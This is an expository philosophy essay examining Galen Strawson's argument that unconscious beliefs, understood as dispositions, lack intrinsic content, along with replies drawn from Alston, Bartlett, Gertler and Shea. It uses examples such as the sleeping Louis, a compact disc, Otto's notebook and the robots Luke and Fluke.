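# Are unconscious beliefs dispositions to conscious states? Galen Strawson's argument that dispositions have no content

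## What are unconscious beliefs, dispositions and occurrent states?

An unconscious belief is a belief that someone holds while not consciously thinking it. The British philosopher Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), gives the example of Louis, who is in dreamless sleep and believes that water is wet. Louis also likes sunshine, prefers black olives to green ones and intends to go to Paris next week, though he is having no experience of any kind. His belief seems to be about water, but he has no conscious thoughts, and it is hard to see what else in him could be about water or anything else.

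Strawson replies that nothing in Louis is about water while he sleeps, because he holds that only experience has content. On his account, the belief is a disposition of Louis's brain to produce conscious thoughts about water when prompted. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what one means by "content", "disposition" and "going on".

### Beliefs that nobody is thinking

Someone awake and reading a menu also believes thousands of things that have nothing to do with food, without thinking about any of them. The sleeping Louis is a clearer example because he has no conscious thoughts at all, so nobody can mistake a passing thought for the belief.

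Nothing keeps Louis from thinking that water is wet, and he would agree at once if someone woke him and asked. His belief is therefore not unconscious in Sigmund Freud's sense. Freud's unconscious holds wishes and ideas that the mind keeps out of awareness because they are painful or unacceptable, and a person may sincerely deny having them. A repressed belief is also unconscious in the wide sense, but it raises separate problems about self-deception. Strawson mentions Freud only in passing, remarking that Freud's theory adds nothing essential to more ordinary cases of unconscious thinking.

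Experience here means consciousness. A state is an experience if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. Pain is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) contrasts a person's fall from a branch, which is not an experience, with the feeling of falling, which is. It also gives an example close to Louis, in which people in dreamless sleep sense and adjust the position of their limbs, though presumably this feels like nothing to them. So a sleeper without experience can still take in information and respond to it.

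A mental state has intentionality if it is about something, as a thought about San Francisco is. The word has no special connection with doing things intentionally. What a mental state is about need not exist, since people have thought about El Dorado and longed to go there.

Content is what a state represents, and a clause beginning with "that" usually expresses it. The content of Louis's belief is that water is wet. A belief that water is dry would also be about water but would have a different content.

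Strawson uses "intentionality" and "content" differently. *Real Intentionality v.2* (2005) reserves "intentionality" for conscious states and uses "aboutness" for the wider property that books and films also have. Strawson calls this a terminological decision. If we adopt it, sleeping Louis has no intentional states by definition, which removes the puzzle without solving it. The question therefore has to be whether his belief represents anything while he sleeps. *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, a 2002 draft, counts the felt character of a taste or a pain as mental content, although Strawson thinks a taste represents nothing. A belief doesn't have that kind of felt character, so the question about Louis concerns representational content.

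### How a disposition works

A disposition is the property of being such that something would happen in certain conditions. For example, a fragile glass would shatter if someone hit it. The blow is the triggering condition, the shattering is the manifestation, and the fragility is the glass's property of being such that a blow would shatter it. The glass is fragile now, even if it never breaks, because calling it fragile is a claim about what would happen if it were hit. Fragility is unlike belief in one respect, since shattering destroys both the glass and its fragility, whereas Louis can think that water is wet every morning and go on believing it.

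Philosophers of mind use the example because of the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle's book *The Concept of Mind* (1949). William Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, credits the book with making the distinction between dispositions and occurrences prominent, and quotes Ryle's remark that glass "may be brittle without ever being shivered". Ryle thought that believing and knowing are like being brittle. In his view, to say that someone has a belief is to say what they would do if certain things happened, and does not imply a hidden event inside them.

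For Alston, a statement is purely dispositional if it means the same as one or more conditionals of the form "if C were the case, X would do R". Suppose a man believes that his boss is coming to dinner. One of the conditionals is then that he will buy Scotch if he wants to please his boss, knows that his boss likes it and knows that there is none in the house.

Most of the manifestations of dispositions that Ryle describes are publicly observable, such as buying Scotch. Strawson's dispositions also have a trigger and an outcome, but the outcome is a conscious state. For example, if someone says of a sleeping woman that she is aware of your existence, Strawson takes the remark to describe her dispositions to be in certain states of awareness, which he considers conscious states.

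Ryle calls a disposition "single-track" if it has one kind of manifestation and "multi-track" if it has many. Sugar's solubility is single-track, because it manifests only as dissolving. A belief is multi-track, because what a person does with it depends on what else they want and believe. Alston's example is the belief that a plane leaves for Paris at 11.30. Someone with this belief will try to board the plane if they want to get to Paris and think there is no other way, but may try to sabotage it if they want to stop all flights to Paris. Each possible desire, including those no sane person has, adds another conditional about what the believer would do, and the list seems endless.

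Fragility can also have many manifestations. Alston points out that a window pane would shatter slightly differently for each force and angle of the blow, so the number of manifestations depends partly on how finely one describes them. But a belief's manifestations can differ in kind, as boarding a plane differs from silently thinking "it leaves at 11.30", whereas two patterns of cracks are variants of one outcome. Philosophers who define a belief as a disposition to conscious states pick one kind of outcome out of many, and others define belief by the whole range.

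The glass is disposed to shatter because of its present structure, which philosophers call the categorical basis of the disposition. Alston describes this basis as a crystalline structure. Glass is not a crystal, but the bonds between its atoms can serve as the basis instead. Strawson describes the basis of Louis's belief as a certain arrangement of neurons in a certain state. This basis is present all night, even if nothing triggers the disposition.

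Not everyone agrees that a disposition must have an underlying state. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong held that calling glass brittle implies that some underlying state is responsible for its breaking. Alston objected that a particle with no internal structure could still react in characteristic ways, and so have dispositions without any such state. Brains have plenty of structure, so the objection has little bearing on belief.

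A harder problem is whether the disposition and its basis are two states or one. Alston thinks the answer depends on how one counts states. One way is to count a separate state for every description that differs in meaning. "Fragile" does not mean the same as any description of atomic bonds, so fragility and its basis count as two states. But this method produces too many states. A man would be in an extra state just because he happens to be as intelligent as some Persian of the sixth century BC he has never heard of. A traveller who learns when a plane departs would enter endlessly many new states, one for each conditional that becomes true of him.

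Alston prefers to say that two descriptions pick out the same state if what they describe makes exactly the same contribution to the thing's causal interactions. The pane's fragility adds no causal power to its structure, so the fragility and the structure are one state under two descriptions. Likewise, a belief is the same state as the brain structure underlying it, even though nobody yet knows how to describe that structure. Alston claims only that this is a reasonable way to count states, and he has no proof that it is better than every alternative.

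If Louis's belief is nothing more than the truth of some conditionals about him, it is hard to find anything in him while he sleeps that could have content. If instead his belief is a structure in his brain, that structure is a candidate for having content, though it would take a further argument to show that it represents water.

### Occurrent and standing states

While washing his hands, Louis may think that water is wet. That thought is an occurrent state, one that is happening at the time. His belief that water is wet, which he keeps while asleep, is a standing state. Strawson notes that "aware" has both an occurrent and a dispositional use. A woman in dreamless sleep is aware of your existence in the dispositional sense, but she is aware of nothing in the occurrent sense. Ryle found a similar difference between verbs. A man can run for two minutes, rest, and start again, but he cannot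 know something in that way.

Strawson uses these terms to sort the candidates for mental phenomena into three classes. The first is experiences, which are always occurrent. The second is beliefs, preferences and memories, which are dispositional and involve no experience. The third is occurrent processes without experience, such as the brain processing that makes vision or mental arithmetic possible. Philosophers disagree about whether any processes in this third class should be called "mental".

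Sorting states into dispositions and occurrences is harder if a state can be both, as Alston thinks it can. Ryle argued that a skill is a disposition and therefore not a happening. Alston thinks this confuses a concept with the thing it picks out. When people could identify an electric current only by what produced it and by the shock it gave to a finger, the current might still have been a stream of particles. Similarly, suppose that "he is paying attention to his tennis stroke" means only that he is ready to react in certain ways. His attention may still last only a second, and this brevity is enough to make it an occurrence, just as a flash of light is an occurrence even if it is perfectly steady while it lasts.

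The basis of a disposition could even be a process. Alston imagines one that repeats every ten-thousandth of a second and underlies a reaction that takes a tenth of a second. The same basis would therefore be present whenever the reaction began.

Even if Louis's belief is a disposition, a great deal is still going on in his head while he sleeps. As Strawson stresses, the cells and molecules of a sleeping brain are always active. Philosophers disagree about whether any of this activity has mental content.

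Gary Bartlett (2017), in *Occurrent states*, rejects two common accounts of what makes a mental state occurrent. According to the first, occurrent states are conscious states. According to the second, standing states are dispositions, and occurrent states are the manifestations of dispositions.

Both definitions have problems. Strawson describes someone who gives up on a problem, spends a few days swimming and walking, and comes back to find the solution obvious. The person may or may not have been thinking unconsciously during the holiday, but if "occurrent" means "conscious", the definition rules out unconscious occurrent thought without any investigation. The definition by manifestations fails to separate the two kinds of state because a disposition can manifest itself in another disposition. For example, a child's capacity to learn French manifests itself in knowledge of French, which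 is clearly a standing state.

Bartlett proposes that occurrent states are internally active: they are processes whose neural properties fluctuate while they last. A rival proposal is that a state is occurrent when it is functionally engaged, meaning that it is causally interacting with other mental states, with input from the senses or with output to the body. This second definition is attractive because it separates what a mind is doing from how it is made up.

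The definitions of "occurrent" give different results even for ordinary behaviour. Suppose Louis steps out of the shower and reaches for a towel without thinking about water. If a state is occurrent when it is functionally engaged, his belief that water is wet is occurrent, because it helps to produce the movement. By Bartlett's definition, the belief is occurrent only if the brain state itself is changing, and it might not be, since a fixed pattern of connections can steer the signals that pass through it. If "occurrent" means conscious, the belief is not occurrent. When Louis is asleep and nothing in his brain is using the belief, it is a standing state by all of these definitions.

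The choice matters to functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Bartlett (2018) argues in *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States* that experiences are processes and that a functional state, as philosophers usually conceive it, cannot be a process. If he is right, functionalists would have to stop identifying mental states by abstract causal roles alone.

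Some doubt that the phrase "occurrent state" makes sense. Matthew Soteriou has argued that some mental states must be occurrent because of their role in experience. Helen Steward (2018), in *Occurrent States*, answers that he underestimates how hard it is to explain how something occurrent could be a state. Storms and conversations occur, for example, but a state such as being married does not. She may well be right about the grammar, but for the question about Louis we can use "occurrent" to mean only that something is going on now, and leave open whether it must be conscious.

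Are unconscious beliefs dispositions to conscious states, then? The main possible answers are these:

- Yes, and the disposition has no content, because only the conscious states it leads to are about anything. This is Strawson's answer.
- Yes, but every disposition points towards its own manifestation, so the belief is about something even in sleep.
- Yes, and the belief has derived content, which it takes from the conscious thoughts it would produce.
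- No, a belief is a disposition to act, reason and feel in many ways, of which conscious thinking is one.
- No, a belief is a present state of the brain with content of its own, whether or not it ever leads to a conscious thought.
- No, because there are strictly no such things as standing beliefs.

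## What is Strawson's argument that dispositions have no content?

Strawson argued for the first of these answers in three texts, but his reasons changed. In *Mental Reality*, his reason was that sleeping Louis is having no experience and only experiences have content. By 2005 he had added that a belief is a disposition, and that a disposition is the wrong kind of thing to have content. The first reason implies that a brain process that solves a problem while its owner is out swimming has no content. The second leaves open whether it does, because the process is going on at the time and so isn't just a disposition.

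### The argument from experience

The argument in *Mental Reality* has five steps:

- (a) All mental phenomena have intrinsic mental content.
- (b) All experiences have intrinsic mental content.
- (c) Nothing that is not an experience has intrinsic mental content.
- (d) So nothing that is not an experience is a mental phenomenon.
- (e) In other words, all mental phenomena are experiences.

A state's content is intrinsic if the state has it in itself. The word "water" on a page doesn't have intrinsic content, because it is about water only through the people who write and read it.

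Step (d) follows from (a) and (c) alone. Strawson takes (b) to be self-evident, and it lets experiences count as mental. He takes (a) for granted, though he later considers whether drawing a conclusion, as when someone reasons from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p", might be a mental operation without any content of its own.

Only step (c) matters in Louis's case. Step (a) is about which things we should call mental, and his belief might have no content whether or not we call it mental.

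Strawson supports (c) by asking what exists at a given time that makes a statement about Louis true. Suppose someone truly says at noon that Louis is thinking that water is wet. His neurons are active, and he is also having a conscious thought, which has content. At midnight, when Louis is in dreamless sleep, someone truly says that he believes that water is wet. He now has no conscious thought to help make the statement true. All that is left in him is an arrangement of neurons and their activity, which a physicist could describe without saying what any of it was about.

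The comparison makes (c) easier to understand but doesn't establish it. Everyone agrees that the sleeping Louis has neurons and no experiences. People who think his belief has content think some of those neurons represent water, and being told that there is nothing in him but neurons gives them no reason to change their minds. Strawson expects them to accuse him of begging the question. He replies that he is trying to express an intuition, not to argue for it.

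### The compact disc and the light show

Strawson illustrates the intuition with a silent room where a compact disc of Beethoven's quartets is loaded in a player. In a sense there is music in the room, and even some particular music, but anyone who knows how discs and players work knows all there is to know about that sense. Strawson thinks Louis's beliefs are present in his sleeping brain in much the same way.

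Strawson has a thought experiment for opponents who might object that Louis's brain, unlike the disc, has content stored in it. He imagines keeping Louis in dreamless sleep indefinitely, taking out his brain and installing it in a machine that produces a light show from whatever neural structure and activity it detects. We could also put the disc of Beethoven's fifteenth quartet in a player that turns the patterns on its surface into coloured lights. Since the disc gives music in one machine and lights in the other, it seems arbitrary to say that the disc in itself contains the music. By the same reasoning, the brain would give conscious thoughts in a body and lights in the machine, so neither is its intrinsic content.

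But suppose we wired the machine to Louis's brain while he was awake and consciously thinking about water. The lights would flash then too, and nobody would conclude that his thought was about nothing. So even if a brain could drive a light show, that doesn't mean its states have no content. Strawson can reply that the waking brain has experience as well as structure, and that the experience has the content. That may be right, but it repeats step (c), and the light show is no new reason to accept it.

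Strawson's other example is a computer program that models the economy of Panama with pie charts and histograms. If its users read the shapes on the screen differently, the same program might model the flow of wind round the Outer Hebrides, so the program itself is no more about Panama than about wind. This is convincing for a program whose only connection with Panama is the way people read its charts, but less so for Louis's brain, which has dealt with water all his life and makes him reach for a towel after a shower. Strawson has to deny that these connections give the brain intrinsic content, and he does, for both the individual's history and the species' evolution.

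Strawson is right if "intrinsic" excludes everything that depends on a relation to other things. But conscious thoughts may fail the same test. In the 2002 draft of *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, Strawson describes two people who have exactly the same experience, as of thinking about a certain statue on Easter Island. One has seen the statue or pictures of it. The other has had a freak brainstorm. Only the first is thinking about the statue, and Strawson says the difference lies entirely in the causes of the two experiences.

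Both people's experiences feel as if they are directed at something, and Strawson counts this felt directedness as part of the experiences themselves. But it isn't enough to make a thought be about one particular statue, and presumably it isn't enough to make Louis's waking thoughts be about water. If causes help determine what a conscious thought is about, why can't they do the same for the states of a sleeping brain? Strawson answers that any brain state has a great many causes, and that only experience can determine which of them it is about. The case for (c) depends much more on this answer than on the compact disc example.

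### How it can be true that Louis believes anything

Strawson thinks it is simply true, and not just useful to say, that Louis believes that water is wet. But he also thinks that no state of the sleeping Louis is about water. These two claims seem to contradict each other.

Strawson raises the objection himself and says he can only repeat the comparison with the disc. It is true that this is a disc of Beethoven's fifteenth quartet, though nothing about the disc is musical in itself. We describe it that way because playing it produces that music. Similarly, we say Louis believes water is wet because, when certain things happen to his brain, he has conscious experiences with the right content.

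In the 2002 draft, Strawson complains that philosophers talk about mental states as if they were things in us, when they are states that we are in. He thinks the noun "belief" is more misleading than the verb "believe". "Louis has a belief about water" sounds like "Louis has a book about water", which is true only if he has a book and the book is about water. "Louis believes that water is wet" is more like "Louis speaks French". That can be true while he is asleep, even if nothing in him is in French at that moment.

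So the two claims are consistent, but this means that a report of a belief can be true even if nothing in the believer has the content that the report mentions. Someone could then argue similarly that Louis can consciously think about water without anything in him being about water. Strawson would reject this, because he thinks that each of us knows from having conscious thoughts that they are about things. We don't have that kind of knowledge of a belief when we aren't thinking it.

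Strawson says that facts about Louis's earlier acquaintance with water are part of what makes it true that Louis believes that water is wet. His opponents can ask what more it would take for Louis's neurons to represent water, if the neurons and his history are together enough to make it true that he believes something about water. Strawson has to say that it would take experience. Someone who doesn't already agree with him will probably think that representing water consists in having those neurons and that history.

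Strawson's view differs from eliminativism and instrumentalism about belief, though he admits that it overlaps with them to some extent. Eliminativists think that belief is part of a mistaken theory of the mind, and that a better theory would do without it. They would say that Louis doesn't believe that water is wet, whether he is asleep or awake. Instrumentalists keep the word "belief" because it helps to predict what people do, and don't think there has to be any further fact about what Louis believes. Strawson, by contrast, thinks that reports of belief can be simply true and that conscious experience is completely real.

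Strawson thinks Louis still believes that water is wet while he is asleep, just as the disc is still a disc of the fifteenth quartet when no one is playing it. So he doesn't hold the view that Palermos considers under the name "epistemic presentism" either, which is that people believe only what they are thinking at the moment. If it were true, Louis would stop believing that water is wet when he fell asleep, and start again if he thought of it at breakfast.

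A reader may still wonder how a belief without content could explain anything. Louis reaches for the towel without consciously thinking about water, but he wouldn't have reached for it if he had believed water was dry. In the 2002 draft, Strawson answers that if this is enough for content, then robots and pocket calculators have contentful states in every sense in which we do. He had already said in *Mental Reality* that everything causally important about content can be present without consciousness. A calculator gives the right sum because its parts interact in line with the rules of arithmetic, and they would do so whether or not any of its states were about numbers.

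This shows that the towel doesn't settle the matter, since a structure could have the right effects without being about anything, but it doesn't show that Louis's belief is such a structure. A philosopher who thinks that being about water is just a matter of having the right causes and effects will accept the comparison and conclude that some machines have contentful states. The draft quotes the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought a robot's thinking that it is raining need be no different from his own.

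### The scanner and the hard disk

The 2002 draft also contains two new thought experiments. In one, Strawson asks readers to imagine aiming a scanner, which he calls a "superpsychocerebroscope", at the sleeping Louis. The scanner's switch has a position A, which reveals all the experience in the brain, and a position B, which reveals everything else, as a perfected physics would describe it. The scanner reveals nothing in position A and an enormous amount of activity in position B. Strawson thinks that none of this activity has the contents of Louis's beliefs.

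When the scanner is used on people who are awake, Position A reveals their current experiences, but none of these makes it true that they hold thousands of beliefs they aren't thinking about. So the point about Louis doesn't depend on his being asleep, though sleep makes it easier to see.

Strawson qualifies his answer in a footnote. He thinks a consistent materialist has to be some sort of panpsychist, roughly someone who holds that there is experience in the basic constituents of matter. If so, there may be some mental content in Louis's particles even in dreamless sleep. But it isn't the content of his beliefs. The particles help make it true that he believes water is wet only in the way that particles without experience would.

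The scanner examines only Louis. If we aimed it at a banknote in his pocket, it could reveal every atom in the paper but not that the note was worth ten euros, because that value depends partly on banks and shops. If the content of a belief depends partly on past dealings with water, the scanner will miss it in the same way. Position A has this limitation too, since it would show no difference between the person who is thinking about the Easter Island statue and the person who has had a brainstorm.

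The hard disk is a more difficult case for Strawson's opponents. He imagines a future device that surgeons could implant under someone's ribs, holding a database that the person could consult just by thinking. If someone asked for the atomic number of platinum, the answer would come to mind as easily as something learned at school. Before anyone connects the disk, the information on it isn't the content of anyone's mind. Suppose we connect it to Louis while he is in dreamless sleep, and he feels nothing. Strawson thinks that anyone who says dispositions can have mental content will find it hard to deny that the information becomes mental content at that moment, and that this should worry them.

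Some of them will readily say yes. Others can say no, because Louis never learned any of this information or accepted it as true, whereas he did at some time come to accept that water is wet. They can also point out that part of the oddity affects Strawson too. He thinks that people believe things in virtue of how they are disposed, and once the disk is in place Louis has the right dispositions, so Strawson seems to have to say that Louis has acquired thousands of beliefs about chemistry in his sleep. He avoids having to say that a piece of hardware has acquired mental content, but this advantage is smaller than the example first suggests.

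In the same draft, Strawson imagines an opponent who proposes, as a compromise, that dispositions have no content but ongoing unconscious processes can have it. He rejects this because he thinks robots and calculators would then have contentful states too. So in 2002 his main reason for denying that Louis's belief has content is still that the belief is not an experience.

### Red things and fragile things

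The last page of *Real Intentionality v.2* contains a different argument. Strawson says it is very odd that philosophers have treated dispositional states as the standard examples of intentional states. His example is the disposition to answer "yes" when asked whether grass is green, if one means to speak truly. He calls it "an elementary point" that such a disposition can't have content in the way an intentional state must.

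He supports the point with two comparisons. Some objects are disposed to cause experiences of red in people who look at them, but this disposition is not itself red. And a fragile object doesn't already have some breaking in it. Similarly, according to Strawson, a disposition to have thoughts with a certain content need not have that content itself.

Written out in full, the argument is something like this:

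1. Louis's belief that grass is green is a disposition.
2. What has content is the manifestation of this disposition, such as a conscious thought that grass is green.
3. A disposition does not have in itself the features of its manifestation.
4. So the disposition does not have content in itself.
5. The neural basis of the disposition does not have content in itself either.
6. So nothing in Louis has intrinsic content when the disposition is not manifesting itself.

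The first two steps are disputed, and Strawson's own example of a manifestation is a spoken answer, not a conscious thought. If we grant both steps, the argument depends on the claim that a disposition lacks the features of its manifestation.

As a general rule this is false. One disposition can manifest itself in another, as the capacity to learn French does in the ability to speak it, so a disposition and its manifestation can have features in common. The examples of red and fragility show that they need not share a given feature. Strawson needs to show that they can't both have content, and two examples about other features can't establish that.

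A disposition can't be red because only things like surfaces and lights have colours. A wider range of things can have content, including laws and promises. Perhaps they have it only because conscious people make them, but we can sensibly say that a law is about fishing, whereas it is absurd to say that a law is red.

The comparison with fragility works well against anyone who thinks that Louis must be having a faint or hidden conscious thought while he sleeps. Such a thought would be like a little breaking inside an unbroken glass. But few people who think his belief has content hold that view. They say that he is in a state that represents grass as green, and that this is different from having a thought. Some philosophers would even use fragility against Strawson, because a fragile glass is in a sense directed at a breaking that may never happen. In *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*,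 Place examines whether such directedness is a mark of dispositions in general and not of minds.

Strawson has a better way to reach his conclusion. Strawson (2006) describes experience as "necessarily occurrent (essentially non-dispositional)", and he said much the same in 1994. If only experiences have intrinsic content, and no experience is a disposition, then no disposition has intrinsic content. This argument is valid and doesn't rely on examples of red or fragile objects. But its first premise is the conclusion of his argument about experience, so it isn't a separate argument about dispositions.

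#### The concession about propositions

Strawson concedes that we may be able to say which disposition it is only by referring to the proposition that grass is green. He thinks this proposition has content but is an abstract thing, not something in Louis.

We often identify one thing by referring to another that it doesn't contain. A cook identifies a soup's temperature by a number, and the number isn't in the soup. We identify fragility by referring to breaking. So having to mention a proposition when describing Louis's belief doesn't prove that the belief has the proposition as its content.

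Still, the choice of proposition is less arbitrary than the choice of number for the soup's temperature. The cook could switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit and use a different number, but we can't describe Louis's belief equally well as the belief that snow is white. And the manifestations of Louis's belief, such as answering "yes" to a question, picking a green crayon to draw a lawn or looking twice at a brown lawn, have little in common except that each makes sense for someone who takes grass to be green. A philosopher who thinks the belief has content can explain this by saying that it represents grass as green and that Louis acts accordingly.

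Strawson needs a different explanation of why we can't swap the proposition for another, and the compact disc suggests one. A disc is a disc of the fifteenth quartet because of the music that comes out when someone plays it, so perhaps a belief is the belief that grass is green because of the conscious thoughts that come from it. The belief would then have content in a derived sense, as a page does. Strawson could accept this without giving up his claim about intrinsic content, but he sets derived intentionality aside early in the paper as having no great philosophical interest.

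#### The neural basis

Even if no disposition has content, the arrangement of neurons underlying a disposition might. Strawson addresses this possibility in a single bracketed sentence, saying he doesn't think anyone will want to look for the content there.

This is surprising, because many philosophers do want to look there, and in 2002 Strawson had described an everyday version of their view. He was replying to the objection that ordinary people think Louis has contentful states while he sleeps. He said they picture beliefs as little sentences stored in the head, ready for consciousness to activate. On this picture the sentences are the basis of Louis's dispositions, and they have content whether or not anything activates them. Strawson thinks the picture is wrong and that ordinary thought is a poor guide here. But even if dispositions have no content, that doesn't show the picture is wrong,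 because a stored sentence isn't a disposition. And if Alston is right that a belief and the brain structure underlying it are one state under two descriptions, we can't settle whether the disposition has content without settling whether the structure does.

#### From an intuition to an elementary point

Strawson became more confident over these eleven years. In *Mental Reality*, he calls the view "only an intuition" and says we needn't choose between it and its rivals. He ends the chapter by saying that the view deserves serious respect, but that we're inclined to use the word "mental" in several conflicting ways. In 2002, he says he isn't really going to argue for the view and presents it as a choice of terminology, though he thinks the choice marks a real difference in nature. In 2005, he says it is "plain" that, on his view, dispositional states can't be intentional states.

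The 2005 paper contains a long argument that, if things without experience could be about anything, almost everything would be about something. Strawson had already concluded in the 2004 version, *Real intentionality*, that intentionality is "essentially occurrent", and he repeats the phrase in the abstract of *Real Intentionality 2* (2006). If the 2005 argument is good, it is a reason to be more confident that only experiences have content, but not a reason to think that dispositions raise a special problem. The paper supports that second claim only by comparing dispositions with red and fragile objects, and the comparison with fragile objects was already in the 2002 draft.

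### Gertler's argument about the boundary of the mind

The philosopher Brie Gertler comes to a similar conclusion about standing beliefs without relying on any claim about content. She starts from an example that Andy Clark and David Chalmers published in 1998. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers think the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people.

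Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, reconstructs their argument as follows. The notes play the same part in explaining what Otto does as the standing beliefs in his brain do. Those beliefs are mental states, and anything that plays the same part as a mental state is a mental state too. So the notes are mental states, and the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Gertler thinks the argument is valid but its conclusion unacceptable. Most people who dislike the conclusion look for a difference between the notebook and the brain. Gertler accepts that there is no important difference, and denies that the standing beliefs in Otto's brain are, strictly speaking, mental states.

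She has three main objections to letting the notebook into the mind:

- The notebook affects what Otto does only by giving him an occurrent belief. If he misread 51st Street as 53rd Street, he would walk to 53rd Street.
- A woman called Elsa might have a demon that reliably put beliefs into her head, and she might have agreed to this beforehand. The demon would then meet the conditions that the notebook meets, so it would be part of her mind. But when Elsa wonders whether a demon is controlling her, she is wondering about something outside her mind.
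- Otto might share the notebook with his twin brother Ingo. They would then share particular beliefs, and Otto would have no better access to these beliefs than Ingo had. Many philosophers think that people know their own minds in a way that nobody else can.

If the mind consists only of occurrent states, it is hard to see what makes Otto the same person after a night's sleep. Gertler replies that Otto's occurrent states belong together because they have a common source, as cars do when they come from the same factory. The brain and its standing beliefs can unite the states of a mind without being part of it, just as the factory isn't one of the cars.

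The argument about misreading is stronger for notebooks than for ordinary beliefs, because Otto has to read his notebook, while Louis doesn't seem to need any intervening thought when he reaches for the towel. In *Privacy and dispositional beliefs*, Gertler later changed the example to give Otto's brain a satellite link to a home computer, much like Strawson's hard disk. The computer detects what Otto needs to know and can either make him think of the museum's address or simply guide him towards 53rd Street. In the second case, the stored information affects what he does without first producing an occurrent belief about the address, so the first objection no longer applies.

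Gertler relies there on privacy instead. Otto can find out what he believes in a way nobody else can, by asking himself where the museum is and seeing what comes to mind. But this works only because he has private access to that thought, so his standing beliefs are private only derivatively. They would be private in this way even if his computer drew its information from a huge database on the internet. Gertler assumes that nobody will want to place such a database on the mind's side of a deep division between mind and world.

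*Overextending the mind?* (Gertler 2007), the published version of the earlier argument, concludes that only "occurrent attitudes and experiences" make up the mind. This matches Strawson's view only if "occurrent" means "conscious". Gertler is willing to read the word that way but avoids defining it that way because philosophers mean so many different things by "conscious".

Another difference is that Strawson's conclusion concerns whether Louis's belief is about water, while Gertler's concerns whether the belief is part of his mind. Otto's notes are about the museum, at least in the derived sense, even if they aren't part of his mind. So someone could accept everything Gertler says about Otto and still think that Louis's belief is about water all night.

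A disposition could also be mental without having content. Gertler, in *A hypothesis*, argues only that if there is a deep difference between the mental and everything else, it comes from the special features of occurrent states. A reader commented that we usually classify dispositions by their manifestations. We call an ability musical because its owner makes music, so a disposition to have conscious states should count as mental. That seems a reasonable way to use the word, but a musical ability makes no sound while its owner is asleep, and likewise calling Louis's belief mental for this reason wouldn't make it about water.

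## Why does Strawson hold that only conscious experience has content?

Even if dispositions have no content, the neurons underlying Louis's belief might have it. Strawson therefore needs a further premise, that nothing in a sleeping brain is about anything in itself. His fullest argument for this, in *Real Intentionality v.2*, is that if things without experience could be about anything, nearly everything in the universe would be about something, and each of these things would be about far too much.

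Leaving derived content aside, if nothing without experience can be about anything, then the sleeping Louis's neurons aren't about water either. Any content they got from his waking thoughts would be derived.

### Puddles, photographs and robots

A puddle may reflect the church of San Vitale, and it seems natural to say that the reflection represents the church. Photographs seem an even better case of representation. Strawson has an imaginary opponent point out that a camera could come into existence by cosmic accident and take excellent pictures. These would apparently be pictures of things, though they couldn't get their content from a designer or a photographer.

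The opponent also describes a robot, Luke, that travels round a room, picks up all the purple pyramids and drops them in a box, which replenishes its energy supply. Engineers built and programmed Luke, so its states may have derived content. Another robot, Fluke, is physically identical to Luke but came into existence by chance. The opponent asks how anyone can deny that some of Fluke's inner states are about pyramids if it goes on finding them for years.

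Strawson replies that anyone who says this about Fluke will have to say it about almost everything. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. There are objectively legitimate ways of dividing what happens in the world into causes and effects.
2. We can do this so that the effects are reliable signs of their causes.
3. So every effect carries information about its cause.
4. In that sense, every effect is about its cause and represents it.
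5. So if things without experience can be about anything, aboutness is everywhere.

Tree rings carry information about past climate, and the flight of a football carries information about the kick. Most of us feel that the puddle is different from the football because we can see the church in it. Strawson thinks we feel this way only because we are used to vision. The church appears in the puddle only to someone standing in the right place. Without an observer, there is just water with light bouncing off it. Traffic noise affects the water too, and a creature with different senses might find a representation of the traffic there. Strawson says the same of photographs: "If any photo has it, so does any photon."

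This is persuasive about puddles, but step 4 is doubtful. If a tree grew a wide ring in a dry year, the ring doesn't carry the information that the year was wet. A belief that the year was wet would be false, but it would still be about that year's weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that the American philosopher Fred Dretske relied on this difference, since a state can represent what isn't so but can indicate only what is.

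A crude causal theory, on which a thought is about whatever causes it, cannot account for error. Suppose a small fox causes Joan to think there is a cat in the garden. Her thought would then mean "a cat or a small fox", and she would be right. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that even newer theories that rely only on information don't fully solve this problem. So Strawson has a good case against theories of that kind. But most of his opponents think that information becomes content only with the help of something else, and he has to show that this must be experience.

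### Four attempts to draw a line

One suggestion is that a state is about something only if it affects what its owner does. Strawson objects that atoms have states like that. If we count only effects that help the owner survive or flourish, we exclude atoms, but we also exclude what he calls a Pure Observer, an intelligent, conscious creature that cannot act to help itself. It might watch the weather and form opinions about it, some of them false, even though none of them ever affect its wellbeing.

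The Pure Observer shows that content doesn't always depend on usefulness. But it is conscious, so it can't show that the useful states of an unconscious thing lack content. There may be more than one way to have content. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea offers sufficient conditions for content in low-level mental processing and leaves conscious states aside.

Many defenders appeal to evolution. The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin because our ancestors' pineal glands helped them by secreting it. A damaged gland still has this function, even if it can no longer perform it. Similarly, a state of a frog's brain might have the function of occurring when a fly is in front of the frog, and could then represent a fly even when there isn't one.

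Strawson objects that evolution also shaped the states that control a developing embryo, so these would have to represent things too. He also thinks it "awfully unfair" that a frog would have states with content while a perfect duplicate that came about by accident would never have any, however long it lived among flies.

Shea has a good answer about duplicates. He imagines that an earthquake strikes an engineer's workshop and happens to assemble a robot, which moves along the workbench and always stops at the same point. One of its components varies with its position, and another, which controls the wheels, varies with its distance from the stopping point. If an accident made the robot stop somewhere else, we couldn't say whether it had failed or just changed its behavior. But suppose there is a power source at the original stopping point, and the robot has recharged there a few times. Reaching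 that point now partly explains why the robot is still running and still goes there. If it stops short, it has failed, and we can explain the failure by saying that one of its components misrepresented its position.

Fluke gets its energy by collecting pyramids, so by the same reasoning it would start to represent pyramids soon after it began working. Shea accepts that a duplicate has no states with content when it first comes into existence, which is much easier to believe than that it never has any.

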